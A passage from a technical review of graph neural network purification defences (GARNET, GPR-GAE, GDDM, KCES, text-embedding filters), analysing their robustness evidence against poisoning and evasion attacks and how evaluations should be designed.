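Deng and colleagues attribute GARNET's result to its kNN graph, which they expect to tolerate shifts in the embedding when *k* is relatively large. The eight-node example supports the basic idea, since a small shift doesn't matter if the neighbours stay in the same order.

For the role of *k*, they cite *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017), but it gives weaker support than the citation suggests. The paper studies kNN classifiers as the number of training points $n$ grows. If *k* stays fixed, the change needed to flip a label shrinks to zero wherever points of both classes can occur. If *k* grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, the classifier becomes as robust as the best possible one.

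With Cora's 2,485 nodes and GARNET's 50 coordinates, that expression is about 990, while GARNET uses *k* = 30. This gap doesn't prove that GARNET is fragile, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, and Wang and colleagues don't know whether such a large *k* is necessary. They consider values of this size too high for practical use. Such a *k* would make no sense for a purifier, because it would link each Cora node to about 40% of the graph.

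A more useful argument for GARNET is the same paper's result that a kNN classifier can be robust, even with a small *k*, where only one class occurs. GARNET should therefore be fairly safe for nodes deep inside a well-separated community, and much less safe for nodes near a boundary, which a targeted attacker would probably prefer. However, the theory assumes that the attacker moves only the point to be classified, whereas in GARNET the other points move too.

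### How much the SVD result should worry users of GARNET

The strongest reason for concern is that both defences rely on the dominant part of the attacked graph. If an attacker makes that part misleading, the later steps have no independent record of the original graph with which to correct it, at least in the standard version without node features.

Deng and colleagues assume that attacks hardly change the dominant part of the spectrum. Chang and colleagues' analysis casts doubt on this for edges between communities, and Mujkanovic and colleagues add direct evidence against it. Their attacks on the SVD defence changed the dominant singular values more, and the small ones less, than their attacks on a GCN did. Even some of the effective attacks on an undefended GCN changed the dominant part of the spectrum.

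Entezari and colleagues would reply that an attack on the dominant layers is noticeable because it changes the distribution of node degrees. But a defender usually has no clean graph for comparison. The degree distribution is also only one of many properties a defender could check, and Mujkanovic and colleagues cite earlier results in which attacks that had to preserve it were almost as effective.

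The attack that broke the SVD defence may not work against GARNET, however. The SVD defence decomposes the ordinary adjacency matrix, in which nodes with many links dominate. A hub whose 100 neighbours have no other edges has a largest eigenvalue of 10, while a fully connected group of five nodes has only 4. The leading components therefore mostly describe the surroundings of large hubs, and edges attached to hubs survive the filtering. GARNET's embedding uses the normalised matrix, in which both structures have a largest eigenvalue of 1. It doesn't favour hubs in this way, so attaching edges to them should be less effective.

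The LowBlow results also suggest that the SVD defence fails partly because, after the decomposition, it passes a dense matrix with negative weights to the network. GARNET uses its coordinates only to decide which nodes are close to each other. Many of the weights can be badly distorted without changing that order of closeness.

So a user shouldn't expect GARNET's accuracy to fall to 9%, but has little reason to rely on the accuracy measured under Metattack. The SVD defence also had respectable accuracy under standard attacks, and GARNET has not been tested against anything comparable to the attack that made SVD fail. The evidence is consistent with any drop between the five points measured under LowBlow and a collapse like SVD's.

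### Attacks on node features

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can change only edges. In a social network, though, an attacker may find it easier to edit their own profile than to arrange new connections.

In GARNET's standard version, feature changes can't affect the purified graph, but they still reach the classifier because the backbone takes the features as input. In the version that also uses features to find neighbours, feature changes can alter the graph too.

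For that version, Deng and colleagues suggest truncating the feature matrix first, but they report no test of this. They expect truncation to give each node neighbours with less damaged features. However, the published algorithm passes the original features to the backbone, so the prediction for a target node would still use that node's own altered features.

The only related evidence is discouraging. The original SVD defence also truncates the feature matrix, and Entezari and colleagues tested it against Nettack with both edge and feature changes. But Nettack mostly changes edges, so the test is weak evidence about feature attacks. In preliminary experiments with feature changes alone, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the defence gave no considerable gain over an undefended GCN, even though the attack was not adaptive. GARNET's proposal might do better because it also rebuilds the graph,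 but it relies on truncating the features, which didn't help in those experiments.

Testing this would need a different baseline, because a network that ignores edges is a natural reference for edge attacks but is vulnerable to feature attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges without using features.

### What a certificate would have to prove

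A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. It gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. When Jin and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, certified defences covered only evasion, not poisoning. Deng and colleagues don't provide a certificate for GARNET.

Suppose one could prove that no permitted attack moves any node by more than $\delta$ in the embedding, ignoring rotations of the whole embedding, which leave all distances the same. The distance between two nodes then changes by at most $2\delta$. A node keeps the same *k* nearest neighbours if its next nearest node is more than $4\delta$ farther away than its *k*-th neighbour. If this held for every node, and no edge length were within $2\delta$ of the pruning limit, GARNET would produce the same graph with or without the attack.

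This would be a strong guarantee. Because GARNET discards the given edges, the backbone would train on the same graph with or without the poisoning, so the poisoning would have no effect. Most defences can't guarantee this even in principle, because some information from the attacked graph always reaches the network.

On Cora the condition is almost certainly too strict, because some of the 2,485 nodes are bound to have 30th and 31st neighbours at nearly equal distances. The perturbation theorem that could supply $\delta$ also needs a clear gap after the last eigenvalue used, and GARNET's use of 50 eigenvectors doesn't guarantee one. A realistic certificate would have to allow a few changed edges and bound their effect on the trained network, which is the hard problem GARNET had seemed to avoid.

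### What a convincing test would contain

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the graphs that their attacks produced and recommend them as a minimum check for any new defence. Running GARNET on these graphs is the easiest test because it requires no new attack, and it should be straightforward since their Cora-ML graph appears to be the one that Deng and colleagues used. The graphs from the attacks on SVD and Pro-GNN would be the most interesting.

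If GARNET lost its advantage over a GCN on even one of these graphs, that would show that the advantage does not hold in the worst case. Keeping the advantage on all of them would be much weaker evidence of robustness, because the SVD defence would also have partly passed if the collection had lacked the graphs designed against it.

The next step is to attack the whole procedure, including the embedding, neighbour search, pruning and training. While looking for harmful edges, the attacker could replace the neighbour search with a smooth function of distance, as Sitawarin and Wagner did for images. The attacker may also need to approximate the eigenvectors, because their gradients become unstable when eigenvalues are close together. The final measurement has to use the real GARNET, with its hard cutoffs and a freshly trained backbone.

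A search that needs no gradients would also be useful, in case the smooth approximation is misleading. For targeted attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues tried each possible edge near the target and kept the most harmful one, which was often their best attack. They could ignore distant edges because their models use only nodes within two steps of the target. With GARNET, an edge anywhere in the graph can shift the embedding, and Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes. The search would have to test a sample of these pairs, so a failed search would be weaker evidence of robustness than it is for an ordinary GNN.

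The results should cover several attack budgets, both targeted and global attacks, at least one large graph, and an equally well-tuned GCN without a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues used the scalable PR-BCD attack on ogbn-arxiv to test a filter based on cosine similarity. The filter helped somewhat against a transferred attack but did slightly worse than a plain GCN against an adaptive one. Graph size alone therefore doesn't justify leaving out adaptive attacks.

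*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes a version of PR-BCD optimised directly against the defended models, whose results differ only marginally from those of the transferred version, but it deliberately leaves fully adaptive attacks out of scope. It assumes a practical setting where neither side knows the other's strategy. This assumption is reasonable for comparing defences against attackers who use standard software. It is less suitable for evaluating GARNET in, say, a fraud detection system, where the attacker has money at stake and can download the defence's source code.

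Wang's edge pruning needs an adaptive test just as much, and one would be easier to design. An attacker can estimate the SPADE scores with a surrogate network and use only edges that rank below the cutoff. Mujkanovic's group used essentially the same approach to bypass the Jaccard filter in half an hour.

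## Learned purifiers and other ways to score edges

GARNET applies the same spectral rule to every graph. One alternative is to train a neural network on many damaged graphs to identify suspicious edges. Another is to keep a fixed rule but score edges by something other than spectral distance, such as how much an edge complicates the learning problem or whether the texts at its two ends have similar meanings.

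### Learning to repair random damage

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) introduces GPR-GAE, a purifier that is a graph auto-encoder, a network that turns a graph into vectors and then reconstructs the edges from them. The classifier is a separate GNN trained on the clean graph in the usual way.

To train the purifier, Lee and Park damage a clean graph at random. They add one and a half times as many edges as it has, hide 20% of the original edges and 20% of the added ones, and give the remaining edges random weights that differ by up to a factor of three. The purifier takes the damaged graph and the node features as input and learns to score original edges near 1 and added edges near 0. This training requires no class labels.

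The encoder has eight filters. The first transforms the node's own features, and each later filter reaches one step farther into the graph, up to seven steps. The weight of each step is learned and can be negative, so a filter can subtract the features of the nearest neighbours and emphasise those of nodes farther away. The decoder scores an edge using all eight outputs for each of the two nodes it connects.

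Keeping the node's own features separate helps with a problem that made the trained-network scores fail. In the earlier example, node $t$ had one genuine neighbour $u$ and three adversarial ones, and a GCN layer moved $t$ closer to the adversarial ones. Averaging over neighbours alone has the same effect, putting $t$ at −0.25, $u$ at 0.5 and the adversarial neighbours at about −0.62. But the first filter, which keeps each node's own features, still gives 1 for $t$ and $u$ and −1 for the adversarial neighbours, so the decoder can recognise the bad edges if the features are informative.

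At test time, the purifier scores the edges, uses the scores as new edge weights, and runs again on the reweighted graph, up to five times. The classifier gets the weighted graph without any cutoff. The stated complexity of a pass is proportional to the number of edges, so the purifier evidently scores only existing edges and can't restore the ones an attacker has deleted. In a test on Citeseer, a single pass with a hard cutoff gave higher clean accuracy than the full procedure but lost more accuracy under attack.

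Lee and Park prove that repeated passes settle on a stable graph if the purifier is a contraction, meaning that each pass shrinks the distance between any two nearby graphs by at least a fixed factor. On 100 pairs of randomly perturbed Cora graphs, one pass left at most 40% of the original distance. If this also held for attacked graphs, the purifier would remove almost all of an attack's effect, because the clean and attacked graphs would converge to the same result, with about 1% of their difference left after five passes.

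The adaptive test shows that it doesn't hold. Lee and Park ran PR-BCD against the purifier and classifier together, after comparing eight loss functions to find the most damaging one. These are accuracies on Cora in percent:

| Attack budget | None | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN alone | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 |
| GPRGNN with adversarial training | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 |

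The purifier does not reduce accuracy on the clean graph here, and it improves accuracy a great deal under attack. Accuracy still falls by 18 points at the largest budget, so edges chosen by an attacker must be harder to undo than random ones. The table does not include a network that ignores edges, but Jin, Ma and colleagues measured about 62% accuracy for one on Cora, with a different split of the data. At the largest budget, the purified graph may therefore give little more accuracy than no graph at all.

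These budgets are percentages of half the summed degrees of the nodes under attack, so they are not perturbation ratios in this report's sense. If the attacked nodes are the test nodes, a tenth of the graph, then a 50% budget allows about 260 changes, which is 5% of all edges and roughly one change per test node.

Lee and Park compared GPR-GAE with other purifiers using attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. On Citeseer with the 50% budget, accuracy was 66.4% with GPR-GAE, 56.6% with the out-of-distribution detector GOOD-AT, 46.7% with truncated SVD and 40.6% with the Jaccard filter. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv, GPR-GAE raised accuracy under the same budget from 33.1% to 42.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.8% to 69.1%.

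There is no adaptive result for ogbn-arxiv because the gradients need too much memory. As with GARNET's neighbour search, an obstacle to computing gradients is not evidence of robustness, although Lee and Park suggest that it could count as an advantage.

### Growing the graph back

A diffusion model learns to reverse a gradual corruption of its training data. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to purification. During training, a random process removes edges from a clean graph step by step until none are left, and the model, GDDM, learns to put them back.

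For each node, the network receives only the node's degree in the full graph, its current degree, and the current time step. It gets no features or labels. At each step of the reconstruction, a formula based on the degrees selects the nodes that should gain edges, and the network determines which of them to connect.

GDDM purifies an attacked graph by starting with no edges and generating a new graph whose node degrees roughly match those of the attacked graph. After each step, it discards any new edge that the attacked graph doesn't contain, so its output is always a subset of the attacked graph's edges. A final filter selects the edges with the greatest squared distance between their endpoints' features and deletes those with at least one poorly connected endpoint.

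The discarding step contributes most to the method's accuracy. Without it, accuracy on Cora was 32.49% regardless of the global attack's budget, compared with 69.80% for the full method at a 25% perturbation ratio. This makes sense, because a model can't infer which paper cites which from degrees alone. The final filter added about 3 points at that ratio. He and colleagues didn't test the filter without the diffusion model, so it's hard to say how much the diffusion contributes beyond removing edges.

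The filter is also cruder than the Jaccard score. Two papers with 15 dictionary words each, three of them shared, have a squared distance of 24, so the filter would treat them as less alike than two papers with five words each and none in common, which have a squared distance of 10.

Against targeted attacks, GDDM uses a different mode. It removes all the edges of the target nodes, leaves the rest of the graph alone, and regrows only what it removed. For this, someone has to tell it which nodes the attacker is targeting. He and colleagues ran both modes against Nettack, with five changed edges per target and only targets that had more than ten neighbours. Accuracy on the targets was as follows, in percent:

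| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 57.64 | 43.33 | 65.81 |
| Jaccard filter | 63.15 | 52.50 | 83.53 |
| Truncated SVD | 64.04 | 57.40 | 77.35 |
| GDDM, targets unknown | 62.13 | 79.06 | 77.42 |
| GDDM, targets known | 78.65 | 81.46 | 86.94 |

On Cora, nearly all of the gain depends on knowing the targets, and without that knowledge GDDM does slightly worse than the two older filters. On Citeseer, knowing the targets hardly matters. A defender who cares about one account could reasonably treat it as the target, but one protecting a whole network gets the weaker results for unknown targets. GDDM also loses accuracy on clean graphs mainly when the targets are unknown. On unattacked Pubmed, it scored 89.13% with known targets and 86.78% without, compared with 89.12% for a plain GCN.

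None of the attacks was designed to counter GDDM. An adaptive attacker could start by exploiting the final filter, which never deletes an edge between two well-connected nodes, however different their features are.

### Scoring edges by a complexity measure

KCES (kernel-complexity edge sanitization) again uses a fixed rule. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a result in learning theory that bounds a network's test error by a quantity that can be calculated before training.

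The method first averages each node's features over its neighbours, as a GCN layer does, and scales the results to length one. It groups the averaged vectors into as many clusters as there are classes and uses the cluster numbers as stand-ins for labels. Then it computes a similarity for every pair of nodes from their averaged vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top x_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x_i^\top x_j)\big)}{2\pi}$$

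This is 1/2 for identical vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. With $y$ as the vector of stand-in labels and $N$ as the number of nodes, the graph kernel complexity is

$$\text{GKC} = \frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

GKC is low when similar nodes have the same label and high when they have different labels. An edge's KC score is the absolute change in GKC from removing that edge. KCES deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores, and passes the rest to an ordinary GNN.

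For example, suppose two nodes have averaged vectors that are perpendicular without an edge between them and have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. If the nodes have labels 1 and −1, adding the edge raises GKC from 4 to about 11. If both have label 1, it lowers GKC from 4 to about 2.4. These changes give the edge a score of 7.0 when it connects different classes and 1.6 when it connects nodes of the same class.

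The example also shows a weakness, since the score ignores the sign. A genuine edge that *lowers* the complexity a lot would get a high score too. The theory doesn't rule this out. Jia and colleagues prove that, after the removal of an edge, the test error is at most

$$\sqrt{\text{GKC}} + \sqrt{\text{KC score}} + \text{a small term}$$

This bound gets worse as the score rises. It implies that removing a low-scoring edge is fairly safe, which is nearly a reason to keep the high-scoring ones. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no direction and rely on experiments to support the claim that attacks create high-scoring edges.

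Those experiments do include the right control. They compare deleting the highest-scoring edges, the lowest-scoring edges and random edges on Cora and Pubmed after Metattack, with 0 to 95% of edges deleted. Deleting the highest-scoring edges worked best, random deletion came second, and deleting the lowest-scoring edges worked worst.

In the main experiment, the attacks poisoned the graph before training and could change up to 25% of the edges. The backbone was a GCN, and Jia and colleagues chose the share of edges to delete, between 10% and 90%, on validation data. The results for Metattack, in percent, were:

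| | Polblogs | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 95.71 | 83.65 | 72.51 | 85.72 |
| KCES, clean graph | 96.01 | 84.04 | 73.02 | 86.17 |
| GCN, attacked | 63.09 | 53.12 | 57.64 | 46.08 |
| Truncated SVD, attacked | 81.28 | 61.92 | 66.29 | 82.75 |
| Jaccard filter, attacked | – | 75.28 | 70.14 | 84.22 |
| GPR-GAE, attacked | 61.61 | 56.24 | 59.48 | 48.32 |
| KCES, attacked | 82.72 | 82.99 | 71.86 | 86.45 |

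A drop of one point on Cora is remarkable, given that the undefended GCN loses 30. The Pubmed result is less impressive than it looks, because Jin, Ma and colleagues got about 84% there with a network that ignores edges. Something similar may explain the result on Flickr, a graph from a photo-sharing site, where KCES had about 76% accuracy on the clean graph and a plain GCN only 56%. The clean graph had no adversarial edges, so that gain can't come from removing them.

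Computing the score naively requires a new matrix inverse for every edge. Jia and colleagues avoid this by using small neighbourhoods around each edge, sampled nodes and incremental updates. On Pubmed, KCES and 200 rounds of GCN training took 6.4 seconds together, compared with 2.3 seconds for the GCN alone, 24.6 for GPR-GAE and 7,340 for Pro-GNN. KCES also ran on ogbn-arxiv, where it reached 58.62% accuracy after PR-BCD had changed 10% of the edges.

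The attacks in these tests don't use the KC score, but an attacker could easily calculate it for each candidate edge and add only those that rank low. The score depends only on the graph, the features and a clustering, so there are no trained weights to guess. KCES also scores each edge with all the others still in place, so several bad edges at one node may partly hide each other.

### Using the nodes' text

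The Jaccard filter compares word lists, which are a poor guide to which edges are suspicious on Cora. Language models can compare what two texts mean even if they use different words. A purifier can therefore compare the language-model embeddings of an edge's two ends instead, and treat the edge as suspicious if they are dissimilar.

Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, propose a purifier based on such embeddings. They report that it makes GNNs substantially more robust and sometimes gives higher accuracy than the clean graph. As with Flickr, the higher accuracy suggests that the purifier also removes genuine edges that were unhelpful for classification.

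Ma and colleagues mostly studied how much language-model embeddings help without any purification. They replaced word-based features with embeddings from eight language-model methods and trained three kinds of GNN on poisoned graphs. Under the stronger of two Nettack settings, a GCN was more accurate with each of the eight embeddings than with word-based features on all four test graphs. The best embeddings raised accuracy on the target nodes from 58.15% to 67.56% on Cora and from 70.93% to 84.76% on Pubmed. Under Metattack with a 20% perturbation ratio, the best results were 80.60% on Cora, up from 74.60% with word-based features, and 84.91% on Pubmed, up from 74.12%.

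The language models may have already seen these papers in training, perhaps along with their fields. Ma and colleagues therefore included a citation graph of computer science papers from 2023 or later, which are newer than the training data of several of the models. The advantage remained. After Nettack, the best method reached 67.49%, compared with 56.39% for word-based features.

These comparisons test features without a purifier such as truncated SVD or GARNET. Better features make the classifier more robust even without purification, so any test of a text-based purifier has to give the unpurified GNN the same embeddings. Otherwise, a gain from the features will look like a gain from pruning.

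The attacks were grey-box, so the attacker knew neither the language model nor the GNN. Some attackers can also edit text, however, and Ma and colleagues found that changing text and edges together did more damage than changing either alone. A purifier that relies on text would also be vulnerable, because rewriting a fake profile to resemble its target's could make the adversarial edge between them look natural.

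### What the defender needs to have

The methods require quite different things from the person who uses them:

| | GARNET | GPR-GAE | GDDM | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | fixed | learned | learned, then a fixed filter | fixed |
| Can add edges | yes | no | no | no |
| Passes | one | up to five | many small steps | one |
| Needs a clean graph for training | no | yes | yes | no |
| Uses node features | optional | yes | in the last step | yes |
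| Adaptive attack tested | no | yes, evasion only | no | no |

The need for a clean graph is probably the most important difference. Lee and Park designed GPR-GAE for evasion attacks, where the training graph is assumed to be clean. If the training graph contains adversarial edges, the purifier learns to restore them along with the genuine ones. That would explain its weak results in Jia and colleagues' poisoning tests, where it gained about three points over a plain GCN on Cora and lost one on Polblogs. These results are a reason for caution about using GPR-GAE against poisoning, but they don't show how well it defends against the evasion attacks it was designed for.

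GDDM partly avoids this problem. Because its network takes only node degrees as input, it can train on one graph and purify another, so a defender who doesn't trust their own citation network might train on a different one. The Pubmed results above come from a model trained on Cora. The two graphs have to be similar, however. Under the strongest Nettack setting, a model trained on molecules reached only 69.73% on Pubmed, compared with 86.94% for the one trained on Cora.

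Attackers mostly add edges, so limiting a purifier to deleting them is not a severe restriction. It also limits the harm a purifier can do, because the purifier can't add links that were never there, whereas GARNET regularly does. But none of the three newer methods restores genuine edges that an attacker has removed.

### Why the accuracies don't line up

The three purifier studies all include truncated SVD as their spectral baseline, but none includes GARNET. Any comparison with GARNET would therefore have to use Cora results from different papers, which is a weak basis for ranking the methods.

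Scores from different papers can't be compared reliably, even when the attack and budget are nominally the same. After Metattack with a 20% perturbation ratio on Cora, the undefended GCN scored 56.28% in Deng and colleagues' tests and 74.60% in Ma and colleagues'. This 18-point difference is larger than the gain from most defences.

Choosing tests where the attack damaged the GCN equally doesn't make the studies comparable either. In the Nettack tests on well-connected Cora nodes, the undefended GCN scored 57.64% in He and colleagues' study and 57.83% in Jia and colleagues'. Truncated SVD should then have scored about the same in both, but it scored 64.04% in one and 74.70% in the other.
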